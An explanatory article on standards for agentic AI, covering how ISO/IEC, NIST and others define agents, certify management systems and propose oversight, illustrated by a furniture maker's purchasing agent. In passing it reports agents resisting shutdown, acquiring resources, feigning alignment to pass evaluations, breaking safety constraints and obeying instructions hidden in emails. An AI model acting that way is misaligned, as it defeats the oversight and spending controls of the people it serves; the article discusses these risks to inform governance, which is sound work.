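# Standards for agentic AI systems

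## How standards give assurance, and how an agent works

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and reacting to the results. Standards bodies still word the definition differently. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy goods, often with only occasional human supervision. Standards for agentic AI systems are agreed documents that set requirements or guidance for how people build, test, connect and supervise these systems. Some of these documents are finished standards, but many are drafts, government guidance or committee plans, which carry less weight.

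Customers, insurers and regulators who rely on an agent can rarely examine it themselves. A standard gives them a fixed text to compare the agent with, and the value of that comparison depends on the kind of standard and who did the checking.

### What a standard is

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, defines a standard as a document that sets out requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. This definition is broad enough to cover documents with very little in common.

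Terminology standards fix the meaning of words. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published one for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. Anyone drafting a contract or another standard can use its definitions instead of writing new ones. Most ISO standards cost money, but the committee responsible for this one backed a request in April 2023 to make it free, according to its history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

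Test standards describe how to measure something. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess whether a neural network's output stays steady when its input changes slightly. A test standard need not contain a pass mark, so a laboratory can follow one exactly and still report a poor result.

Product standards place requirements on the thing itself, such as the spacing of the pins on a plug. Software seldom fits a gauge so neatly. The joint ISO and IEC committee for AI came near to this kind of document in April 2023, when it agreed to hold a ballot on a project of requirements for functional safety and AI systems. (Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls working properly.)

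ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation and how it runs its processes. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, a company that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Organisations with high-risk AI systems must also assess the impact of each system and control how they design it. Independent auditors can check all of this. But a certified company may still deploy an agent that overspends, because the auditor examined the company's procedures and did not have to observe the agent in operation.

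### Who writes standards, and how

ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, first met in April 2018. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is developing the standards that the European Commission requested in May 2023 to support the EU's AI Act. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes guidance and measurement methods and contributes to standards work elsewhere. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols for exchanging data over the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards for the web.

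Each standards body has its own rules, but they all develop standards in broadly the same way. *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction from the AI Standards Hub, describes six common stages, beginning with a check that the work is necessary. SC 42 follows the ISO and IEC procedure. The *ISO IEC Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), the rulebook of its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, puts a preliminary stage before the formal proposal so that a committee can explore a subject without yet committing to a standard. SC 42 had a framework for the data life cycle at this stage in April 2021 and agreed to move it to a ballot that October.

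National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, then have three months to vote on the proposal. Companies and universities take part through these bodies. ISO requires a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of those members must support the project and nominate experts to work on it. A proposal that matters to only two or three countries therefore fails.

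The experts form a working group and write a working draft (WD). The wider committee comments on a committee draft (CD) and can send the text back to the working group. The national members then vote on a draft international standard (DIS) in a 12-week ballot under ISO's *stage codes*. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A last vote on a final draft may follow before ISO and IEC publish the text.

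The letters in front of a document's number matter because a committee can delete a project at several stages. "CD" marks a committee draft, which the committee may still rewrite or abandon. ISO also publishes technical reports (TR) and technical specifications (TS), whose numbers look much like those of full standards. A technical report contains information but no requirements. A technical specification contains requirements, usually on a subject where there is not yet enough agreement for a full standard.

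Developing a standard can take years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management-system standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, and the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. The International Chamber of Commerce acknowledges that standards work is often slower than AI development because many parties have to contribute and reach agreement. It also warns that some participants use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests. National votes and comment periods let others object, but smaller companies often don't take part or don't know about the process.

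### From a requirement to a claim

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. For example, the requirement for a fire door is that it hold back a fire for thirty minutes. A laboratory, acting as the assessor, burns a sample door in a furnace. The record of that test is the evidence, and the claim is the label on every door the factory makes to the same design.

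Any link can fail while the others hold. If the requirement is too lax, passing an honest test proves little. A laboratory that depends on one manufacturer's fees has a reason to be lenient. The furnace test may also not support the label, for instance if the factory changes the glue after the test. The arrangement works for doors because they are so alike and do not change their behaviour once installed.

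Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements. A test measures a sample, an inspector examines an item or site, and an auditor reviews an organisation's practices and records. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the requirements are met. Manufacturers can also declare conformity themselves, and large customers sometimes send their own staff to check. These routes deserve very different levels of trust, even when the standard is the same.

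Outside certifiers also need checking, so standards bodies write requirements for them. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 agreed at its meeting in October and November 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Without such requirements, two certifiers could do very different amounts of work before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A standard is voluntary unless a law cites it, a government department makes it a condition of purchase, or a contract requires it. A supplier that promises in a contract to conform to a standard breaches the contract if it departs from that standard. In the EU, a product that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO standard that the European bodies have not recognised remains voluntary in the EU.

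The International Chamber of Commerce notes that a standard cited in law can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the law. The Chamber represents businesses and wants governments to rely more on market-driven standards, but its account of how standards acquire force is sound whether or not one shares that wish.

### The agent loop

A single-shot model returns one output for one input. For example, an employee pastes in three suppliers' quotes and asks which is cheapest. The model answers, and the employee decides what to do. A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it.

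An agent has the same sort of model at its centre, with more software around it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this software a scaffold. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the scaffold as giving the model tools and managing the loop. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The model by itself only produces text. When that text is a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

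Suppose a furniture maker sets up a purchasing agent. The agent can read supplier emails, compare quotes and place orders of up to €5,000, and anything dearer goes to the purchasing manager for approval. Stocks of cabinet hinges are low, and one job might run like this:

1. The manager sets a goal: 2,000 hinges, delivered by the 20th, at the lowest total cost.
2. The model drafts a plan, which is to find past suppliers, ask for quotes, compare them and order.
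3. The model requests a tool call, here a search of the company mailbox for hinge suppliers, and the scaffold runs the search.
4. The result comes back as text. It contains three names and a complaint about one supplier's late delivery in the spring.
5. The model selects the next step in the light of that result. It sends requests to the two punctual suppliers and then, to get a third quote, searches the web for another firm.
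6. The scaffold saves the quotes and promised dates to memory. Replies may arrive days apart, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the scaffold supplies it again.

The agent repeats the last four steps until it places an order, asks the manager for help or reaches a limit on time or computing. No programmer wrote this path in advance. If the mailbox had held no complaint, the agent might have gone to the three old suppliers without searching the web. Two runs with the same goal can therefore involve different tools and different companies.

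Mistakes also have further-reaching effects than they do with a single-shot model. If the agent misreads a price per hundred hinges as a price per hinge, the error affects its comparison of quotes and then its choice of supplier. The agent then places an order that commits the company's money, perhaps before anyone has checked its work. A person who reads only the final confirmation will see an order for the right number of hinges and may not realize that the agent passed over a better quote.

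The furniture maker can write the spending limit into the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow, or build it into the ordering tool, which then rejects any order above €5,000 whatever the model requests. The second way is much more reliable, but it still lets through two orders of €4,000 on the same afternoon unless the limit also applies to total spending per day or per supplier. An assessor would need a written decision on what the limit covers before testing anything.

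### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed at a given rate, most often 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it indicates difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years to go from approved project to publication. At the present rate,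 task length would double about ten times in that period.

The week is approximate because METR mostly estimated the human times for its new tasks. The tasks are also weighted towards software, where a program can often check the answer. Everyday assignments are harder for agents. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents finished an estimated 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share was 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

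Buying hinges takes far less time than a week's programming, but the furniture maker would hardly accept an agent that got only half its orders right. It would want to know how long a task the agent can complete 99 times in 100. METR does not report that figure. Measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

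## What counts as an AI agent

Assessing a furniture maker's purchasing agent requires a standard that applies to it. A standard's scope states which systems it covers, and that scope is only as clear as the definitions it uses. If "AI agent" can mean almost any program, the requirements will be too weak for a system that spends money or too strict for one that sorts mail.

People drafting standards for AI agents have no agreed definition to use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers still disagree about what a system must be able to do to qualify as an agent, although computer scientists have used the term since the 1970s. Developers disagree too. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would cover a payroll program that runs every month. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs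 its own process and its use of tools, which excludes the payroll program.

### Four definitions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989) carries the most formal weight because it is a finished international standard. It defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. It separately defines "automated" as working without human intervention under specified conditions. The definition doesn't require a language model, a tool or a plan, so a chess program qualifies, and arguably a thermostat does too. The standard came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

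NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, mentions "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" but does not explain the term further. NIST's earlier call for public comments, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (8 January 2026), describes an AI agent system more fully, as one that plans and takes autonomous actions that affect the real world. Under this description, the system consists of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software, which gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

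NIST also limited the comments it wanted to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots, and systems that retrieve documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. These limits define the scope of a consultation, not the term "agent", but they make a usable test. A week later, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice about the same request from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), described agent systems as ones that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards goals "without constant human intervention". This description omits the generative model and its tools, so it again covers a thermostat.

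Australia's Digital Transformation Agency announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which is best-practice guidance for government agencies, on 4 June 2026. The addendum defines an AI agent as a software component that takes in inputs, keeps an internal state, and selects and carries out actions through tools. It defines agentic AI as a "system pattern" in which coordinated agents or AI systems go through several rounds of perceiving, reasoning and acting.

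The DTA defines an agent as something that executes actions, but it also writes that many AI agents stop at predictions or recommendations. Its definition also requires an agent to pursue its goals "within assigned permissions and constraints". Read literally, this excludes software that a company deploys with no limits, even though such software is among the systems that most need a standard.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official and industry texts, including the EU AI Act, which does not define agents. It then draws its own research definition from the documentation of six developers. Under this definition, an agentic AI system pursues defined goals by perceiving its context, planning, and executing multi-step actions through tools, external systems and other agents. It does so "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", adapts to human feedback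 and stays within prescribed guardrails.

### Agency, autonomy, automation and capability

These definitions use words that people understand in incompatible ways, especially "autonomous". Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight". The purchasing agent is automated when it orders €900 worth of hinges, but it isn't autonomous in this sense, because the manager sets its goal and it cannot choose a different goal or domain. ISO/IEC calls a system that works under such outside constraint "heteronomous".

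NIST must mean something else by "autonomous actions", since hardly any commercial agent could act autonomously in the ISO/IEC sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as most people understand it, as how far an agent's designers let it operate without the user's involvement. The difference could matter in a contract. If a supplier promises special controls for "autonomous" agents and cites ISO/IEC 22989 for its definitions, the promise may not cover any of its agents.

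Agency is harder to define. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is nearly the everyday meaning of autonomy. A standard needs to distinguish agency, which is whether the system chooses its own next step, from autonomy, which is how far it may go before a person steps in. The purchasing agent has agency because its model chooses each tool call based on the last result. Its autonomy is the €5,000 it may spend without approval. If the furniture maker cut that limit to zero, the agent would still search, compare and choose as before.

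General capability, the range of tasks a system can do well, is separate from agency. Osmond and Jego criticise the G7's guiding principles on AI for singling out the most advanced models. They point out that a leading model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model running in a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the distinction into a procedure. An organisation rates an agent on five capability levels, then decides how much autonomy to allow it. The rating informs that decision but does not determine it. The furniture maker might therefore install a much stronger model but keep the same spending limit until it has seen a few months of orders.

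### Five hard cases

The table applies the four definitions literally to five systems. Several of the verdicts are open to argument.

| System | ISO/IEC | NIST | DTA | Osmond and Jego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that searches the web once | Yes | No | An agent, but not agentic AI | No |
| Fixed workflow with one model call | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command | Probably | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
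| Purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group of agents, none of which acts alone | Unclear | Yes, as one system | Yes, as agentic AI | Yes, as one system |

A chatbot that looks up a shop's closing time for a customer meets the ISO/IEC definition, because a search is an action taken in response to an input. But it fails NIST's test because it changes nothing outside itself, and it fails Osmond and Jego's multi-step requirement because it takes only one step.

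In the fixed workflow, a program passes each incoming invoice to a model, receives a cost category and books the invoice under it. Programmers set every step in advance, so the model does not determine what happens next. *AI Insights Agentic Workflow*, a UK government paper, likewise contrasts agentic AI with software that follows "step-by-step, hard-coded instructions". But the workflow still changes the company's books, and a wrong category can be as expensive as an agent's mistake. Leaving such a system out of a standard for agents makes sense only if another standard covers it.

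The coding assistant is the hardest case to classify. It plans, writes a command, waits for the programmer's approval, runs the command and reads the result. NIST evidently regards such systems as agents, because its questions include approvals for consequential actions among the controls that agent systems might have. Osmond and Jego treat autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution, so the assistant has no autonomy until the programmer turns the confirmations off. Under a standard that used their account, changing that one setting would move the same product in or out of scope.

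The furniture maker could divide its purchasing among three agents. One finds suppliers, another compares their quotes and the third drafts the order, which an ordinary program sends once all three have finished. An assessor who examined each agent separately would find none that could spend money. NIST avoids this problem by treating sub-agents and the software that coordinates them as parts of one system. ISO/IEC's word "entity" leaves open whether to treat the group as one.

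Some European texts make the opposite mistake and define agentic AI too narrowly. According to Osmond and Jego, the European Commission's 2025 report on agentic AI and guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor both reserve the term for systems of several coordinated agents. The original purchasing agent would not count because it works alone. Osmond and Jego object that the capacity for harm comes from the tools and the loop, however many models are involved. They are right, at least in this example, because splitting the purchasing job among three agents would not make the orders any larger.

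### The planned amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053

SC 42 has started updating its vocabulary. The committee held a plenary meeting in Sydney from 20 to 24 October 2025. The following month, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that upcoming amendments would add concepts and terminology related to agentic AI to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053. The latter is a framework for describing AI systems that use machine learning.

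The newsletter is based on the meeting's documents, not on first-hand attendance. Potter, who also followed the plenary from a distance, links revisions of the same two standards to "agentic AI" in *Watching the Shift* (2025). Both official project titles are simply "Amendment 2", with no mention of agentic AI.

Both projects are at an early stage. ISS's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a project record at the Serbian standards institute, shows that the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 entered SC 42's work programme on 26 October 2025. ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* shows that the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 followed a day later. Each entered at stage 20.00, the start of the working-draft phase. The same ISO page mentions a draft prepared by a working group, but gives no date for it or for any later stage. Neither amendment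 is among the committee drafts that ISO (2026) listed for July 2026.

Germany's standards body, DIN, has opened a project to adopt the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 in Europe through CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* lists the start date as 16 December 2025.

The agentic amendment would appear in the second half of 2028 if it moved at a similar speed to an earlier amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, on generative AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) was already passing resolutions about the generative AI amendment in April 2024. The vote on the draft closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) has a European publication date of March 2027.

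Anthropic (2026), replying to NIST's request for comments, wrote that the lack of a settled definition is "in some ways" healthy, because developers are still experimenting with many kinds of system. A definition fixed in 2024 might well have described the wrong ones. Until a definition is settled, buyers and auditors must write their own into each contract or use one so broad that it includes thermostats.

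### Yes or no, or how much

All four definitions are yes-or-no, although words such as "minimal" and "a range of" leave room for argument. Other researchers prefer levels. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats being an agent as a sliding scale, with people giving up more control as the system becomes more autonomous.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades agents from L0 to L5, much like the levels for self-driving cars. An L0 agent has no autonomy, which is equivalent to hard-coding a task, and an L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions. The boundary between L2 and L3 is the most interesting for a standard. An L2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control back to a person.

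*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this scale to working agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, and placed them at L2. The agents had plenty of freedom to act, but they could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

An assessor could easily mistake the purchasing agent for L3 because it stops at €5,000 and waits for the manager. The ordering tool enforces that limit, so the model need not recognise anything. An L3 agent would notice, for example, that a €600 quote had contradictory delivery terms and would ask the manager before ordering. To award L3, an assessor would have to put the agent in many such situations and count how often it asked.

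A scale based on the user's role is easier to check, because an assessor could largely determine an agent's level from the product's settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five such levels and treats autonomy as a design decision. Its example varies an agent's autonomy on a single request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI, while the model's capability stays the same. A buyer could not use the level to judge whether the agent should have that much autonomy.

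Some scales also combine the range of tasks a system can do with its independence from oversight. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the lowest grade covers a system that can do a single automated task, the next covers a range of tasks, and the highest covers all tasks without oversight. An agent that only buys hinges, but does so without oversight, has no obvious place on this scale.

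The main argument for levels is that they allow oversight to be proportionate. As the same paper points out, they help determine where and when different kinds of oversight are needed, so a system running a predefined workflow does not face the same checks as one that acts independently. The argument for a yes-or-no definition is that a standard must either apply to a product or not. For example, a customer cannot enforce a contract clause about AI agents if the definition leaves unclear whether the product is one.

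Osmond and Jego go further and call levels of autonomy a fallacy. They argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in kind, because software runs the model in a loop and executes its output as tool calls. They are right that this difference is structural, and an assessor can check for it by inspecting the software. But degrees of autonomy are still useful. Two purchasing agents with identical loops need different supervision if one can spend up to €50 and the other up to €50,000.

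Their more practical warning is about regulators turning a scale back into a threshold. If a rule defines "agentic AI" as starting at level 4, agents at level 3 are exempt, even though they already plan and carry out multi-step actions with tools.

Any threshold for counting as an agent gives providers a reason to keep their products below it. A provider could ship a product with confirmations switched on, call it an assistant and leave customers to switch them off. It could also sell the three-part purchasing system as separate modules, each of which only makes recommendations. But providers also have a reason to call their products agentic, because the word helps to sell software. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Bristows, notes that market labels can be broader than what a product does, and advises looking at what the system can do within its permissions and controls.

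Drafters could follow that advice by basing the scope clause on two factual questions: whether a model chooses the next tool call, and whether any of those calls can change something outside the system. The assessor would answer both for the whole product, in the most permissive configuration the provider supports, and levels could then determine how strict the requirements are. Drafters would still have to settle edge cases such as a single web search, which strictly speaking makes a persistent change outside the system because it leaves an entry in the website's log.

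## Whether agents need standards of their own

Singling out agents in a scope clause is worthwhile only if they need requirements that other AI systems do not. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 substantive comments on agent security that NIST received in March 2026. Commenters generally treated agents as different in kind from both chatbots and traditional software, but their most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks.

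The case for new requirements has five premises:

1. Agents act, so an error can take effect before anyone reviews it.
2. An agent's path to its goal is open-ended, so nobody can list its behaviour in advance.
3. Agents exercise authority that belongs to someone else.
4. Agents combine parts from several suppliers.
5. Existing AI standards assume a bounded system with a stated purpose and outputs that a person can review.

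If all five hold, agents need requirements that existing standards lack. But those requirements could be added to an existing standard as easily as put in a new one.

### How well the premises hold

The purchasing agent can order hinges hours before the manager checks its work. Docusign's comment to NIST described a scenario involving a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

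But acting before human review distinguishes agents only from chatbots, not from ordinary business software, since stock-control programs have long reordered parts without it. People can also undo many mistakes. If the hinge supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, a wrong order does little harm as long as the manager checks it the same day. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, wants human confirmation for consequential actions such as financial transfers, but not for routine ones.

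Ordinary software follows a fixed path, but a purchasing agent might write to a firm nobody at the company has heard of and accept a substitute hinge. Testing the underlying model in conversation reveals little about how the agent will act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which leading models with tool access kept to safety constraints in fewer than 60% of tasks, well below the rate in non-agentic tests.

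A standard does not need to list every path if it can list every permitted action, as in the "pre-approved action catalogues" that CCIA suggests. A catalogue works well for an ordering tool that accepts only a product code, a quantity and a price, but badly for email, because a tool used to request a quote can also send "we'll take 10,000". The supplier could treat that message as an order even though the agent never used the ordering tool.

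The agent also spends the company's money and writes in its name. Boston Consulting Group told NIST that the security question therefore shifts from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to execute. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that US federal definitions of a security incident do not fit harm done by an authorised agent. Companies have always delegated authority to employees, though, and many of the controls on a purchasing clerk, such as a spending limit, would also work for an agent. But an agent might obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, which a clerk would rarely do.

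The supply chain is the weakest reason for new requirements, because cars and accounting software also combine parts from many suppliers. The furniture maker may rent its model from one company and its scaffold from another, and an update to either could change what the agent orders. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and that their providers may have different duties. Agents add a new difficulty when they start using a component on their own, such as an online quotation service that the agent finds during a search and that has no contract with the company.

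The premise about existing standards has the most direct evidence. According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, draft guidance on human oversight that went to ballot in November 2025, assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. They also find that ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 standard on assessing an AI system's impact, suits a single agent but has no method for identifying everyone affected when one agent passes work to others.

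Defenders of the existing texts can reply that their definitions already allow for autonomy. Osmond and Jego quote NIST's description of AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the EU AI Act uses almost the same wording. Both cover agents without naming them. But a standard can cover a system and still contain few requirements that are useful for it. The purchasing agent is a fairly easy case, since it has one purpose, a few tools and orders that a manager can read. An office assistant with access to every account in the company, or a group of agents, fits the assumption much less well.

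### Technology-neutral standards and ISO/IEC 42001

People who think existing standards are enough for agents argue that these standards are technology-neutral, meaning they set aims for any AI system without prescribing how it works. CCIA takes a similar position, although it mostly discusses laws. It wants government to define the safety outcomes and let companies decide how to build agents. It says existing voluntary frameworks and consumer-protection law already provide a baseline, and new laws should address only demonstrable gaps.

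Neutral wording also lasts longer. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU legislators chose a neutral definition of an AI system so they would not have to update it for each new architecture.

CCIA's own comments show the limits of this position. The association calls the lack of standardised testing a significant barrier to adopting agents and describes current evaluation methods as "in their infancy". A neutral requirement to test an agent is of little use to a buyer if every supplier tests differently.

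ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known neutral standard, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. It requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, determine its own role (such as provider or user) and decide which activities its management system covers (ISO, 2023). Top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then assesses risks, selects controls to treat them, and assesses the effects on individuals and society. It must also monitor the results, carry out internal audits and correct failures.

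The furniture maker might record that its agent buys supplies, make the purchasing manager responsible for it, identify duplicate orders as a risk and introduce a daily spending cap. The standard has an annex of reference controls, but an organisation can omit those it does not need and add its own. The furniture maker would list its controls in a "statement of applicability" and give reasons for including or leaving out each one. Another company could decide that a monthly spending report was enough, and both might pass their audits.

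Nannini and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation and not to people outside it. This objection is overstated, because the impact assessment the standard requires covers individuals, groups and societies. They are right that a certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

The certificate covers the management system, not any particular agent, and its scope can be narrow. The certification body LRQA (2025) approved the AI management system of the British firm ANS Group as a user of a third-party Copilot tool, and for support, consulting and training for customers. Someone who saw only the standard's number might assume the certificate covered an AI product ANS had built.

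AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified organisation can be a single department. A new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable procedures are in place. The furniture maker could therefore be certified before its agent had placed any orders.

Even a certificate that covered the purchasing department would not show how often the agent chose the right hinges, or whether it would obey a hidden instruction in an email. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The nearest control directs organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems, but prescribes no particular measures. An auditor can confirm that the furniture maker wrote and ran a test, but the standard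 sets no minimum score.

Certification bodies work under rules meant to prevent misunderstanding. One rule, quoted in a presentation by IAS (2021), a US accreditation body, is that a company's statements on packaging must "in no way imply" that a product, process or service is certified. Official announcements can still give the impression of a stronger assurance. When UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, it described the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe".

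### The NIST framework and Berkeley's profile

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's context and what could go wrong), Measure (testing and tracking those risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them).

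The furniture maker could use all four functions but would have to work out the details. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes that the functions provide a vocabulary for risk management without showing how to apply it to agents. For example, a company that knows it must measure risk still has to decide whether to test the agent's reply to one email or a whole purchase lasting several days.

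A profile fills in such details for a particular technology or sector and keeps the framework's structure. NIST has already published one for generative AI. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi were among the many respondents who wanted agent-specific additions of this kind instead of a parallel framework. A company that already organises its work around the four functions could adopt these additions without starting again.

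FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that two American bank associations also asked for "technology-agnostic" guidance aligned with existing frameworks. They still wanted agents to have a new "nutrition label" documenting their purpose, data dependencies and safeguards.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a detailed example in February 2026, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors. Despite its title, the profile is a set of voluntary recommendations. It builds on the NIST framework and adds guidance for systems that plan over many steps, act on their surroundings and delegate tasks (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026).

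Under Govern, the profile grades autonomy from L0 (none) to L5 (full) and recommends stronger oversight for agents at L4 and L5, including emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. It also assigns responsibilities along the supply chain. A buyer such as the furniture maker should write agent-specific safeguards into its contracts and require vendors to disclose an agent's level of autonomy.

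Under Map, the profile adds risks that a single-shot model hardly raises. One agent's error can spread when others reuse its output, and an agent might acquire resources for itself or resist shutdown. The profile also warns that abilities can be more dangerous in combination. For instance, because the purchasing agent can both read emails and place orders, an outsider's email can influence how the company spends its money.

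Under Measure, evaluators should compare a group of agents' results with those of single agents working on parts of the same task, with the system's past results and, where figures exist, with human performance. Tests should include partial system failures and tight deadlines. For security, evaluators first assess the fixed protections outside the model and then the model's resistance to malicious instructions.

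Under Manage, the profile recommends giving an agent no more access than its job needs. It assigns routine actions to automated monitoring, anomalies and high-stakes decisions to human reviewers, and the most critical issues to a senior committee. It advises treating an agent as untrusted and confining it if its reasoning is not transparent enough.

Some of these recommendations are poorly suited to small jobs. To limit misinformation, the profile calls for human approval of any external communication. If the furniture maker applied this literally, its manager would have to approve every request for a quote, and the agent would save little time. CCIA's advice to reserve approval for consequential actions is better suited to buying hinges.

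The profile lists several limits. Organisations classify agentic AI inconsistently, which makes recommendations hard to harmonise. Methods for measuring long-term harm are underdeveloped, as are methods for detecting deceptive alignment, in which an agent misrepresents its aims to pass an evaluation. Managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and competition may discourage companies from committing them. Many existing frameworks focus on the model, which may not be enough once tools and other agents are involved.

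Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agent risk, but argues that it repeats the model-centred approach it warns about. The profile suggests human checkpoints after a certain number of calls to other software or a certain time without supervision, but the agent may have already made the important decision by then.

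The article promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, and it overstates the problem when it claims that agents do not work in steps that allow for checkpoints. Each tool call is a separate event, and the scaffold can hold any of them for approval. The criticism of counting calls is fair, though, because a checkpoint after 50 calls would come too late to stop a bad €4,900 order on the tenth.

### New standards for agents

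jedilawyer and Valz, in *Standards for Agentic Systems*, were early advocates of new standards. They compared agents to the early web, when the same page looked different in different browsers, and noted that no standards body was working specifically on agentic systems. Standards bodies have since taken up the subject, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reported in September that there were still no widely accepted standards for agents' audit logs, safety tests, alignment benchmarks or architecture documentation.

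General frameworks are unlikely to fill these gaps. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework clarify what an organisation should govern. They don't specify where software should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence a company needs to replay a disputed action. The furniture maker might log only completed orders, while another company logs every quote its agent rejected. An auditor could work out why the other company's agent chose its supplier, but not why the furniture maker's agent did.

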